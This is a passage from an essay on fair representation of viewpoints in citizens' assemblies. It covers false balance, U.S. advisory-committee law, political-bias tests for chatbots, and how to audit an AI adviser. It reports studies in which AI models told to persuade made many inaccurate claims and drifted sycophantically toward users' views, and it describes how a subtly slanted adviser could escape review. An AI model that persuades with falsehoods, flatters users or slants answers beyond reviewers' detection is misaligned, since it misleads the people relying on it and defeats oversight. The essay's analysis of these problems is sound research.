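Giving equal treatment to a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one creates false balance. Journalists have done this by following a professional norm of quoting both sides. Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it, although climate scientists were far less divided.

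This finding describes only the articles, but experiments suggest that readers are affected. In a study published in 2013, Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke gave people articles about the false claim that vaccines cause autism. People who read an article presenting both sides were less certain that there is no link than people who read only the evidence against a link. Derek Koehler later told people how many economists took each side of several questions. Compared with participants who saw only the numbers, those who also read a comment from one economist on each side saw less difference between questions on which economists nearly all agreed and questions on which they were divided.

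Koehler's result suggests that if both sides get equal time on the lorry question, telling members that every engineer agrees might not undo the impression left by the two speakers. Aldermouth could instead address the mistaken belief without giving it an advocate. An engineer could tell members that many residents think the bridge is strong enough, present the test results, and answer questions from the haulage firm. Residents who held the belief would learn why the organizers rejected it.

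Organizers can also apply the word "settled" too broadly. Scientists agree that human activity is warming the climate, but that doesn't settle whether a particular tax is worth its cost. Someone who opposes the tax may accept all of the science. If organizers treat that person as a denier, they use agreement about a fact to exclude one side of a policy dispute.

Even experts sometimes reject a view that turns out to be right. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall argued that a bacterium caused many of them, and they won a Nobel Prize for the work in 2005. If a citizens' jury on ulcer treatment in 1983 had heard only views with broad expert support, it would not have heard theirs. Public opinion also changes. In 1996, Gallup found that 27 percent of Americans thought the law should recognize same-sex marriages, and in 2021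 it found 70 percent. A rule that admitted only positions supported by at least a third of the public would have excluded that view in 1996.

These examples are easy to remember because the outsiders won. Most rejected medical theories stay rejected, and a jury doesn't have time to hear them all. Organizers can reduce the harm of excluding positions by publishing the ones they turned down, the reason for each decision and the evidence that would change it. For ulcers, that evidence might have been a trial in which antibiotics prevented relapses. An assembly that meets over several months can reopen its list if such evidence appears, but a weekend deliberative poll usually can't.

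### "Fairly balanced" in American law

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires each panel that advises the federal government to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents and the functions it performs. There were 916 such panels in 2006. The law doesn't list the points of view, and American courts have struggled for decades to decide which ones count.

*Fairly Balanced* (Brown, 2008) describes earlier drafts of the law that were more specific. One bill would have given at least a third of the seats to people competent to represent the public's interests. Another would have required members to represent those with a "direct interest" in a committee's purpose. Congress adopted neither formula, but courts have often relied on the second when interpreting the law, which gives people affected by a committee's work a claim to a seat.

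In 1983 the National Anti-Hunger Coalition sued for a place on a commission that President Reagan had created to look for savings in government. Nearly all of the commission's members were corporate executives. A court at first refused, because the commission's task seemed too narrow to affect people receiving food assistance. A few months later the same court sided with the coalition, because the commission had begun looking at specific benefits. A list of affected people can therefore go out of date while a panel is working. If Aldermouth's members start to discuss moving the ambulance station, residents near the new site become affected too.

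Six years later, a consumer group challenged a committee on food safety. Six of the committee's 18 members worked for the food industry, according to Walters's *The Justiciability of Fair Balance under the Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2012), and the plaintiffs said that the committee had no consumer representative with expertise in public health. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case, but its three judges disagreed about whether that was right and on what grounds. Judge Laurence Silberman thought that courts couldn't decide such cases. He pointed out that any member could claim to represent consumers, because everybody eats. He called the relevant points of view "virtually infinite" and feared that judges could reduce them to a manageable number only by treating them like political parties. Walters writes that by 2012, two federal appeals circuits treated balance as a matter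 that courts can't judge, while at least two others were willing to judge it but deferred heavily to the agencies.

Brown identifies a double standard in how officials fill the seats. They judge experts by professional competence and representatives by political interests. In guidance from 2000, officials even expect representatives to bring "a particular bias". By dividing people this way, they assume that experts' interests don't need balancing and that representatives have no expertise worth hearing.

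Both assumptions often fail. A federal committee on tobacco, set up under a 2009 law, gave votes to seven healthcare professionals, a government employee and a member of the public, but not to the tobacco industry's three representatives. The cigarette company Altria objected that four of the voting members had conflicts of interest. Walters reports that these members had regularly worked as paid witnesses against tobacco companies and as consultants for firms that sold products for quitting smoking. They may still have been the best judges of the science, and Altria had obvious reasons to attack them, but a test of competence alone would not have raised the question of conflicts of interest.

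In another case, mine owners wanted someone who understood diesel processes on a board that reviewed research on diesel exhaust. The court answered that scientific review was politically neutral and required only expertise in the scientific method. Brown disputes that such review is free of social values. The owners had an interest in the result, but they may also have known something about diesel engines in mines that the reviewers didn't.

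Brown proposes to choose both kinds of member for their perspectives, meaning the questions, concerns and knowledge that people acquire through shared experience or training. A cancer patient knows what it is like to have the disease, and an oncologist knows how to treat it. Neither needs to stand for a fixed position. In Aldermouth, organizers would ask what the engineer, the shopkeeper and the dialysis patient would each notice that the others might miss. This approach suits a mini-public because its members are supposed to learn and change their minds, but it doesn't shorten the list, because there are at least as many perspectives as interests. Brown accepts that anyone who attributes a perspective to somebody must be open to challenge.

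In a current dispute about vaccines, a court did enforce balance. In 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., replaced all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on vaccines. Judge Brian Murphy found in March 2026 that the new committee probably violated the law. Only six of its 15 members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026). The government argued that the members had a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds. Murphy replied, in effect, that the range of backgrounds has to fall within the relevant expert community.

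Murphy's ruling applied a rule of expert support, which is reasonable for a committee with a technical task. The medical groups that sued had also argued that most of the new members shared Kennedy's opposition to vaccines. Murphy relied instead on the members' qualifications and the hurried appointments, so his reasoning would be of little help in challenging a panel of 15 well-qualified specialists who all think alike.

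Enforcement has also been disruptive. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that the order blocked 13 members from serving and that the committee has not met since. Three judges heard the government's appeal on October 6, 2026, and the chief judge, David Barron, said Murphy had not explained why blocking the members was justified. Organizers of a mini-public should therefore settle disputes over which positions count as sides before the first session, when they can still add a witness without cancelling the event.

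Walters suggests that courts stop counting members and instead read the committee's record to see whether it includes every relevant viewpoint. This would remove much of the duplication problem, because six members who make the same argument have added only one viewpoint. Someone would still have to decide what is relevant, but an objector could name the missing viewpoint, and Aldermouth's organizers would have to point to the page where it appears or explain why they left it out. That only works if the proceedings leave a public record. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Energy Department had broken the same law in creating a climate panel, according to Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026). Environmental groups had said the panel worked in secret and wasn't balanced.

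### How AI developers measure even-handedness

Companies that build chatbots also need a list of sides when they test for political bias. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gives a model paired requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. In one pair described in eWeek's *Anthropic*, the model must argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and then that it weakens healthcare. The test scores whether the two answers are equally detailed and engaged, whether they acknowledge counterarguments, and whether the model refuses either request.

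In November 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66, Fortune (2025) reports. Two later Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, scored 95 and 96 percent, according to Anthropic's *Election safeguards update*. The small gaps at the top mean little, because AI models also grade the answers and don't always agree. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* says Claude may give more weight than GPT-5 to whether the paired answers match in substance and presentation. Anthropic has published its method and data, a useful precaution when a company tests its own product against competitors. It also concedes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", as Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes.

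Paired requests suit a dispute with two recognized camps, but using them assumes that whoever wrote the pairs chose the right camps and that both deserve an equally good answer. If a tester asked an AI adviser to argue for closing Aldermouth's bridge and then against it, the adviser could earn full marks without mentioning the option of a weight limit. If the tester asked for arguments that the bridge can and can't carry 40-tonne lorries, the adviser would score best by defending both claims equally well. That might be right for a school debating exercise, but it would be false balance in a briefing.

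The method also tests how a model responds when someone asks for one side. A member of a mini-public is more likely to ask "what would happen if we closed the bridge?", and a model that argues equally well for and against closure may still answer that question unfairly.

OpenAI's test, introduced in October 2025 in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, comes closer to this situation. It uses open-ended questions meant to resemble real conversations. The Decoder lists five faults that graders look for: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason. According to MediaPost, one-sided coverage counts as a fault only where "multiple perspectives are warranted".

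That condition spares the model from having to give a false claim equal space. But someone must first decide which questions warrant more than one perspective, and readers can't tell from the final score how that was decided. If the graders consider the effect of closure on trade settled, a one-sided answer passes. OpenAI also left out answers that rely on web search, because choosing sources involves separate systems. If an adviser searches the web during an assembly, most of its slant could come from the choice of sources.

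Researchers can also ask the public to judge whether answers are slanted. Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, Stanford Graduate School of Business reports. After a small change to the instructions, many of the models took a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. This measure needs no list of sides, because each user brings their own idea of what is missing. But it shares the weakness of any rule based on public support, since few users would notice that an answer left out the dialysis patients, even if they can detect a partisan tone.

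A more ambitious aim is to cover the whole range of reasonable views in a single answer. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues called this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of ideas that a society treats as acceptable at a given time. In 2025 Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues developed a score for how many of a question's distinct viewpoints an answer represents, and found that the models they tested fell well short of full coverage.

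Coverage is the closest match to what a briefing should do, but it clearly depends on the list of positions. An answer that explains only the full repair and closure to cars covers everything on a list of those two positions. If the list also includes the weight limit, the same answer covers two thirds of it. If postponement and a new bridge further upriver are added as well, coverage falls to two fifths, although the answer hasn't changed. Removing a position as unreasonable therefore raises the score of every adviser that ignored it.

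### An empty chair for the absent

These measures all start from views that somebody has already put forward. In *The Empty Chair* (2025), Suyash Fulay and Deb Roy of MIT tried to use a language model to identify people a group had left out. They describe a three-day assembly of 19 undergraduates on how their university should meet its climate commitments. The students had volunteered, and most already cared about sustainability, so the group lacked staff, faculty and anyone indifferent to the subject.

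On one day the students split into four groups to draft questions for a panel of experts. For half an hour the tool only recorded and transcribed what they said. The facilitators then had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent three people with a stake in the outcome whose perspectives were missing from the conversation. Each had a name, a life story, an income and a political leaning. The students read the biographies and picked one person to hear from. The model then wrote in that person's voice about what they disagreed with and what the group had overlooked. It could also suggest a question for the experts.

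Owners of small local businesses came up often. One complained that the students' enthusiasm ignored costs, and two groups later drafted questions about how the university's policies would affect small firms. A student remarked that an invented owner, Tony, cared about climate change but couldn't afford to act on it. Students rated the tool 6.16 for sparking discussion of missing perspectives and 5.61 for usefulness, apparently on a seven-point scale. They also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them than before the assembly, but the day included other discussions and there was no comparison group.

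The suggested questions scored lower, at 5.42, and the groups left most of them out. Students found them too general, probably in part because the model's published instructions were to keep its questions "relatively general" and not too specific to the person's background.

Through those instructions, Fulay and Roy also helped pick the absent people. They told the model that these people should not be undergraduates, suggested other university affiliates and people in the Boston area, and required at least one person with little interest in sustainability. The model chose three people within those limits, and the students decided which of the three to hear. This procedure was likely to produce someone like a conservative shop owner. It could also have produced someone in a distant country who would suffer from a warmer climate, but that was less likely.

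The choices seem to have been good in this case, since they challenged what the group already believed. In Aldermouth, a slanted adviser could use the same tool to fill the chair with a child who has asthma, a pensioner who fears traffic and a cyclist once hit by a car. Each would be a plausible resident with a fair claim to attention, but all three would support closure. Members might not object, because the exercise would look inclusive.

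We also do not know whether the invented people spoke accurately for the real ones, because Fulay and Roy did not ask any business owners or university staff to judge what the model had said on their behalf. They cite earlier research in which language models predicted minorities' opinions less accurately than other groups' and sometimes produced caricatures. The tool may therefore be least reliable for people like the dialysis patients, whom a random sample is also most likely to miss. One student worried that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices", and proposed that it list missing points without pretending to be a person.

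Aldermouth could use it that way before sending out invitations. The organizers would ask several models, with differently worded instructions, whom each plan for the bridge might affect. They would then publish the instructions and the combined list so that residents could add to the list. If dialysis patients appear on it, or if a nurse writes in to say that they should, the organizers can call the hospital and invite one of them to speak.

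## Why vetting a document does not vet a conversation

The board can check how Aldermouth's briefing treats the full repair, the weight limit and closure because the briefing is one finite text, every resident gets the same copy, and nobody changes it after the board signs it off. A reviewer who finds the ambulance delay on page 12 knows that it is on page 12 of every resident's copy. Conversations with an AI adviser have none of these properties, even if the adviser works from the approved briefing.

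### From one text to thousands of answers

Residents choose what to ask a chatbot, so a board can't approve all of its answers in advance. *Beyond the Townhall* describes an experiment in which 200 people studied a plan to replace parking on a city street with bike lanes and trees, and then discussed it with two chatbots. Three quarters of the questions they asked the factual chatbot about subjects in the briefing went beyond what the briefing had told them. One person asked whether the new trees would take root.

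Participants also stop seeing the same information. The researchers modelled their briefing on a real city's consultation documents, which left out the project's cost, but they gave the cost to the chatbots. Only 36 percent of participants asked about it, and the others never learned it. In Aldermouth, a resident who asks how much the town would save by closing the bridge to cars will hear about the £9 million. One who asks what happens if her mother has a stroke will hear about the ambulances. Even if both answers are correct, the two residents will vote on the basis of different facts.

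A chatbot's answers also change. Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so the same question can bring a different answer a minute later, and everything said earlier in a conversation affects what comes next. Developers also replace models without changing their names. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared two releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, as persuaders on political issues. The later release moved people's opinions 3.5 percentage points further, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. If Aldermouth's board had approved GPT-4o after testing it in the autumn, the test results would have been a poor guide to the release available by the spring.

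### What a clean sample proves

If 200 residents each ask the adviser 20 questions, it will give 4,000 answers. At 100 words each, they come to 400,000 words, compared with perhaps 8,000 in a 20-page briefing. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each answer would need about 133 hours.

Reviewers could read a random sample instead. Suppose they read 300 answers, which takes ten hours, and find nothing wrong. If one answer in a hundred were bad, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. So they can say with 95 percent confidence that less than about 1 percent of all the answers are bad. But 1 percent of 4,000 is 40, and if each bad answer went to a different person, one resident in five received one. To lower the limit to 10 bad answers, the reviewers would have to read more than 1,000 without finding a fault.

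This assumes that reviewers recognize bad answers. If they miss half, the same clean sample is compatible with about 80 bad answers.

Wrong answers may also be concentrated in a few subjects. Suppose 60 of the 4,000 answers concern ambulances and half of those are wrong. A random sample of 300 would miss all 30 wrong answers about one time in ten. Reading all 60 ambulance answers would take two hours. Organizers should read every answer on the most disputed subjects and sample the rest, although this helps only with subjects they already know are disputed.

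### A slant too faint for any single answer

An adviser can also slant the result without giving a bad answer. Suppose residents often ask what closing the bridge would mean. A fair adviser might open with the saving half the time and the lost road link the other half, but Aldermouth's adviser opens with the saving 60 percent of the time. Each answer is accurate and has to open with something, so a reviewer has no reason to reject any of them.

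Reviewers can detect the slant only by counting answers. Of 300 such answers, about 180 would open with the saving, compared with about 150 if the split were even. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

*Beyond the Townhall* reports such a count for one of its two chatbots, which was meant to help people reflect. About 82 percent of its replies contained at least one word about social life or the people who would benefit. The researchers used the count to check that the chatbot had treated two groups of participants alike, and it had. Each reply may have been unobjectionable, but a driver who lost a parking space might also want a count of how often the chatbot mentioned people like him.

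Reviewers have to decide what to count and what result would be fair. An even split between the saving and the road link is one possible standard, but an ambulance driver might consider it biased. Aldermouth could avoid part of this dispute by having the opposed reviewers who vetted the briefing pick ten important facts from it before the event. Anyone could then count how many conversations mentioned each fact.

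Organizers could instead compare votes after giving the adviser to half the residents, chosen at random, and only the briefing to the rest. They wouldn't need to know which words carried the slant, but a mini-public is too small for the comparison to reveal much. With 100 people in each half and opinion evenly divided, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 5-point shift caused by the adviser, organizers would need nearly 1,600 people in each half. Adjusting for people's opinions before the event would reduce that number, but probably not to 100.

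### What a conversation adds to a written message

How much a hidden slant matters depends on how much a conversation can change people's views. The largest body of evidence comes from the three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. They could leave after two exchanges but on average stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. A control group had no such conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' final ratings, in percentage points.

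Some participants instead read a 200-word message that the model had written. Conversation shifted people's views by 2.9 points more than the message with GPT-4o and 3.6 points more with GPT-4.5, which made it 41 and 52 percent more persuasive. This implies an effect of about 7 points for the message and 10 for the conversation. Nine minutes of talk contain far more argument than 200 words, so a longer document might have closed some of the gap. An organizer who uses a chat adviser still faces the larger effect, because the extra material comes with the dialogue. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained, so persuasion at a weekend event could still influence a referendum held weeks afterwards.

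The researchers gave the models one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the person added only 0.4 points in total. Fears that an adviser will use people's personal details to persuade them therefore look exaggerated for these models, which date from May 2025 or earlier.

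Greater persuasion came with lower accuracy. Across all the models, 81 percent of claims were accurate. When the March 2025 release of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62 percent were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of several draft replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose replies for some open models. This raised those models' persuasive effect by 2.3 points and lowered the accurate share of their claims by 2.2 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would have an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30 percent of claims inaccurate.

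Fact-checking may not solve the problem, because the falsehoods seem to be a by-product of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Another kind of training made the open models' claims about 5 points more accurate and left their persuasive effect almost unchanged. The researchers didn't test a fully fact-checked persuader, but removing every false claim from Aldermouth's adviser might leave most of its influence in place, because residents would still hear many true claims chosen to favor one side.

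### Chatbots with instructions to inform

All those models had orders to persuade. An adviser with orders to inform should push less, and developers have tested several on voters.

*BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, reports on a chatbot for California's November 2024 ballot measures. The chatbot used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant passages in a chosen source and a language model writes an answer from them. The source was the state's official voter guide, which gives each measure four or five pages, including arguments from both sides. The researchers assigned each of 1,463 Californians to one of three measures, then randomly gave them either the chatbot or the guide itself as a web page.

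With their source in front of them, the two groups did about equally well on basic questions. On questions whose answers were deeper in the guide, chatbot users got 89 percent right, compared with 76 percent for readers. The chatbot users were also about half as likely to be certain of a wrong answer. A week later, without either source, the groups scored the same. The chatbot helped people find facts but not remember them, which limits its value to an assembly that votes weeks after its members ask their questions.

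After the election, the researchers asked participants how they had voted. The ranges in the table follow from the standard errors that they report.

| Measure | Voters | Change in Yes vote among chatbot users | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage of $18 | 262 | +1.0 points | −10 to +12 |
| Local rent control | 218 | +8.6 points | −5 to +22 |
| Tougher penalties for some theft and drug crimes | 240 | +9.0 points | −3 to +21 |

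Ash and colleagues reasonably read these as imprecise estimates of no effect, since every range includes zero. But the ranges also include effects large enough to decide a close vote, such as the one on the minimum-wage measure, which lost by less than 3 points. All three estimates lean toward Yes. Weighted by their precision, they average about 6 points, with a range from −1 to +13, so chance could explain the lean. Even a trial several times the size of a mini-public therefore couldn't distinguish a fair chatbot from one that pushed voters by 5 points.

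BallotBot also shows how much text an auditor would have to check. It gave about 6,800 replies averaging 96 words, or roughly 650,000 words in total, from at most 15 pages of the guide. About a third of the queries were quiz questions that participants had pasted in. Voters with their own concerns would probably ask a wider range of questions.

Voting-advice chatbots explain parties' positions and help people compare them with their own. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* describes a chatbot that answered from official party documents. Its developers tested it in three experiments with young adults. There were nearly 2,900 participants, all under 35 and without a party, according to a University of Toronto news article (Macdonald, 2026). They learned a good deal about the parties' positions, but the chatbot had weaker effects on which party they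 preferred. Semra Sevi, one of the researchers, says it did not lead them to take up a party. This is reassuring evidence that the chatbot did not push people toward one party overall, but the average could also stay the same if it pushed different people in opposite directions.

Other developers have relied more on what users say about the chatbot. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas. Its AI guide drew on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election site, and users rated the guide accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with people who used whatever source they preferred, they also reported choosing candidates closer to their own policy views. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025) gave 331 Germans a chatbot in the week before the 2024 European election.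 It ran on GPT-4o with detailed instructions but no vetted source. Users tended to agree that they understood the political landscape better, with a median rating of 5 out of 7, but the study did not test their knowledge and had no comparison group.

Ratings like these can't settle whether a chatbot is fair. In the German study, the further right people placed themselves, the more likely they were to see bias. They may have noticed a slant others missed, or expected one. The sample leaned left, so the average rating mostly reflected the views of people on the left.

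The street experiment in *Beyond the Townhall* comes closest to what a mini-public might do, because participants received a shared briefing first. The paper argues that conversation is a poor substitute for a briefing because people don't know what they have failed to understand, so they don't ask about it. The experiment randomly varied whether the briefing was text with pictures or a narrated video walk down the street. Among people who watched the video, 54 percent of questions were about subjects in the briefing, compared with 45 percent among those who read the text, though the gap could be chance. If the gap is real, a memorable briefing keeps more of the conversation on subjects that a board has checked.

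That experiment provides little evidence about whether the chatbots changed anyone's mind, because everyone had access to both and at least 95 percent of each group approved the project. Some participants found the chatbots neutral, while others compared them to a "salesperson" for the plan.

### Drift toward the user's own view

A chatbot's stated position can also shift toward that of the person it is talking to. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recruited 266 Americans and had about two thirds of them debate GPT-4o on an everyday controversy, such as whether high schools should require community service. They told the model to argue against whatever the person believed. After at least ten minutes of debate, they had it rate its agreement with the statement under debate in light of the conversation.

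The model's rating moved by about 1.2 points on a five-point scale, generally toward the person's view. It moved by about 1.5 points when the model also had information about the person's background and opinions, though this difference may be due to chance. On average, the rating ended nearer the middle of the scale but did not switch sides. Participants noticed that the gap between their view and the model's had narrowed, but they underestimated by how much.

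The model's replies changed too, which matters because people in an ordinary chat don't see such a rating. When participants reasoned with the model, appealed to emotion or told a personal story, it shifted its position in the next reply about 40 percent of the time, based on another model's labels of the transcripts.

The participants' own opinions barely changed, but this probably conflicts less with the findings of Hackenburg and colleagues than it seems to. The control group in the debate study read a fixed statement against their view, so the study compared conversation with a written message. An advantage of 3 points on a 100-point scale would be about 0.12 on a five-point scale, which is the difference Jiang and colleagues found. With fewer than 90 people in each group, they couldn't distinguish it from zero. The two studies scored opinion change differently, so the close match may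 be a coincidence.

Users of other chatbots have noticed something similar. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, some German participants worried that the chatbot echoed their exact opinions, while others praised its counterarguments. In the street experiment, eight of the 200 participants remarked without prompting that the chatbots flattered or agreed too much. One complained that such systems "simply agree with everything you say".

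Suppose a cyclist and a shopkeeper in Aldermouth each talk with the adviser for ten minutes, and each hears mostly arguments for their own side. If other residents' conversations go the same way, and equal numbers support and oppose closing the bridge, the adviser's answers will balance across the whole group. Someone who checked only the totals would find nothing wrong, although hardly anyone received balanced advice. If 62 percent of residents oppose closure at the start, most conversations will tilt against it too.

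To detect drift, reviewers would have to compare the answers that supporters and opponents received, or the first and last answers in each conversation. They can do this if the system records users' positions. On CivicChats, from the University of Chicago, users can mark themselves as yes, no or undecided and update this as they go. CivicChats also has a mode that argues against the user, which might counteract drift, but the model in the debate study had much the same assignment and still drifted.

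### Vetted sources and a frozen model

Organizers can restore some of the conditions that made the briefing checkable, most commonly by letting the adviser answer only from approved documents. The factual chatbot in *Beyond the Townhall* had facts from the city's planning documents and instructions to say when information was missing. It and the companion chatbot mostly kept to the facts provided. In one conversation, repeated prompting led a chatbot to go beyond them, and in a handful of others a chatbot converted a figure into the participant's currency or units. The information was still correct each time. Some users were annoyed that the factual chatbot wouldn't answer more of their questions.

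Limiting the adviser to approved documents protects well against false claims and keeps out unvetted material from the web. But the adviser can still choose what to take from those documents, what to put first and how to describe it. A larger collection lets it answer more questions but also gives it more room to choose. If the board forgot to include the foundation survey, the adviser won't mention it.

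Refusals can be slanted too. BallotBot replied that it had no answer in about 11 percent of cases. Suppose Aldermouth's documents give the costs in plain sentences but the ambulance times only on a scanned map. The search software will find the costs and miss the map, so the adviser will tell residents it has no information about ambulances. Organizers could publish a list of unanswered questions every evening and have the board answer them for everyone. Such a list would also have exposed, on the first day, the cost missing from the street briefing.

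Freezing the model and its instructions prevents an update from changing the adviser between the test and the event, so the board can rehearse hundreds of likely questions on the same system residents will use. Turning down the randomness makes answers to identical questions more alike, but residents will word their questions differently and reach them through different conversations. *Beyond the Townhall* used a single frozen model and still cautions that another run of the same model could behave differently. Freezing also doesn't prevent drift within a conversation. It preserves any slant the model already had, and organizers who discover one after testing must either keep it or use a version that nobody has tested.

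### Open transcripts and shared questions

If transcripts are published, outsiders can check them. The shopkeepers could search all 4,000 answers for "trade", and a statistician could check which argument usually came first. Software can help when there is too much to check by hand. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and on a subset its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Such a tool can find false claims. Given a list of essential facts, it can also find conversations that left them out, but it won't detect the omission of a fact that isn't on the list.

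Timing and privacy limit this repair. Transcripts published after the vote can discredit the result but not improve it. A resident who knows her neighbours will read her question may not ask about her mother's stroke. Removing names protects privacy less in a group of 200 people from one town. Organizers could publish only the answers, grouped by subject, but readers would then not see the earlier exchanges that reveal drift.

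Another option is to have residents question the adviser together. Small groups could submit questions, and the adviser could answer 40 of them on a screen in the hall. The board would then have 40 answers to check, and everyone would have read the same ones. Opponents could object on the spot. The adviser couldn't tailor its answers to each listener, though it might start to favor the views of whoever speaks most or of the majority in the room. In the trials above, people used the chatbots individually, so there is no evidence yet on how an adviser behaves with a crowd.

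Residents would probably ask fewer questions in a group than in private. *Beyond the Townhall* cites research in which students asked a private tutor far more questions than they asked in a classroom, and Aldermouth's quieter residents might ask none. Group questioning also won't correct a slant that nobody in the hall notices. If the adviser frames the choice as cars against people, 200 residents will hear that framing at the same time, and it will shape their discussion.

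### Correction by people

Finally, organizers can have someone correct the adviser. A human expert might approve each answer before it appears, which is feasible for 40 answers in a hall but not for 4,000 on phones. Otherwise, the expert has to correct mistakes afterwards. Conversations in the persuasion experiments contained an average of 5.6 checkable claims, and 16 percent of those claims were inaccurate. At that rate, 200 residents with one conversation each would receive about 180 inaccurate claims. An adviser that sticks to vetted documents should make far fewer, but the expert must still find them, and a correction may not undo a mistake's effect on a resident's opinion.

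Correctors look for errors, so this repair works best against false claims and least well against emphasis and order. If the expert tells the adviser's developers to mention ambulances more often, the shopkeepers will approve, but the cyclists will want to know who authorized the change. The corrector can also introduce a slant by checking one side's claims more strictly. Critics accused the organizers of the Dutch climate assembly of this. Aldermouth could reduce that risk by appointing two correctors, one from each camp, and recording every request they make, including those the organizers reject.

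A correction should also reach more people than the original answer did. Suppose the adviser wrongly tells one resident that ambulances could still use the bridge after it closes to cars, and she repeats this at her table. If only she receives the correction, the seven people who heard the claim from her will go on believing it. The organizers could read corrections aloud before the next discussion, when the whole table is present.

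## AI advocates arguing against each other

Two human correctors can follow only a small part of what an AI adviser tells 200 residents, but another AI system could follow all of it. Aldermouth could therefore replace its single adviser with two AI advocates, one arguing for closing the bridge to cars and the other for the full repair, and let them answer each other in front of the members. If the advocate for closure doesn't mention ambulances, its opponent can win votes by bringing them up. The risk of losing votes this way should discourage both advocates from deceiving the members.

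Since the 1980s, economists have developed theories about what people can learn from rival advisers who want to influence them. In 2018, AI researchers separately arrived at the idea of having advocates argue against each other, while looking for ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors.

### What opposed advisers reveal

Courts and parliaments have long relied on opponents to bring out the facts. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) assumed that listeners can verify what they hear, and found that whether this approach works depends on the listener.

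A listener who knows which facts matter and what the adviser wants may not need a second adviser. If a councillor knows that ambulance times matter and the cycling campaign's adviser never mentions them, she can infer that the figure is bad, because the adviser would have quoted a good one. The adviser then gains nothing by hiding it. But a resident who has never thought about ambulances won't notice the omission, and most members of a mini-public are in that position.

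Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between advisers is not generally enough for listeners who lack prior knowledge or sophistication. But if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for either. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) give the central condition that, whatever the facts are, at least one adviser must want them known.

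The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argue for hiring two opposed advocates instead of one neutral investigator. Finding information takes effort that an employer can't observe, and a neutral investigator may stop early. Two advocates either find more or cost less to motivate. An AI adviser doesn't get bored, but it still has to stop searching at some point, and an instruction to find everything that favours one proposal probably leads it to information that a general request for "relevant facts" would not.

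### A hidden delay and four premises

For rivalry to expose a slant, four things have to be true:

- The advocates have opposed interests, so that whatever hurts one helps the other.
- Both can get at the same evidence.
- The audience can check the claims they make.
- Each has enough time to reply.

Suppose 58 percent of Aldermouth's members would vote for closure if nobody mentioned the four-minute delay for ambulances. If the closure advocate discloses the delay and explains that the town could station an ambulance there, support falls to 52 percent. If the closure advocate hides the delay and the repair advocate exposes it, support falls to 45 percent, because members also start to doubt the rest of the closure advocate's case.

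Let *p* be the chance that the opponent exposes the delay. The closure advocate can expect 58(1 − *p*) + 45*p*, or 58 − 13*p*, percent of the vote if it hides the delay. That is less than 52 percent when *p* is above 6/13, or about 46 percent, so an advocate that is trying to win should then mention the delay. The table starts with all four premises holding and then drops them one at a time.

| Situation | Chance of exposure | Points lost if exposed | Expected vote if it hides the delay |
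|---|---|---|---|
| All four premises hold | 90% | 13 | 46.3% |
| The repair camp also wants to avoid the subject of ambulances | 0% | 13 | 58.0% |
| Only the closure camp has the ambulance records | 20% | 13 | 55.4% |
| Members can't check either side's figure | 90% | 3 | 55.3% |
| The repair advocate has time to answer one point in three | 33% | 13 | 53.7% |

The first row is the only one in which the closure advocate does better by admitting the delay. In each of the other rows, one premise fails, and that is enough to make hiding the delay better for the advocate, even though the town still has two advocates arguing.

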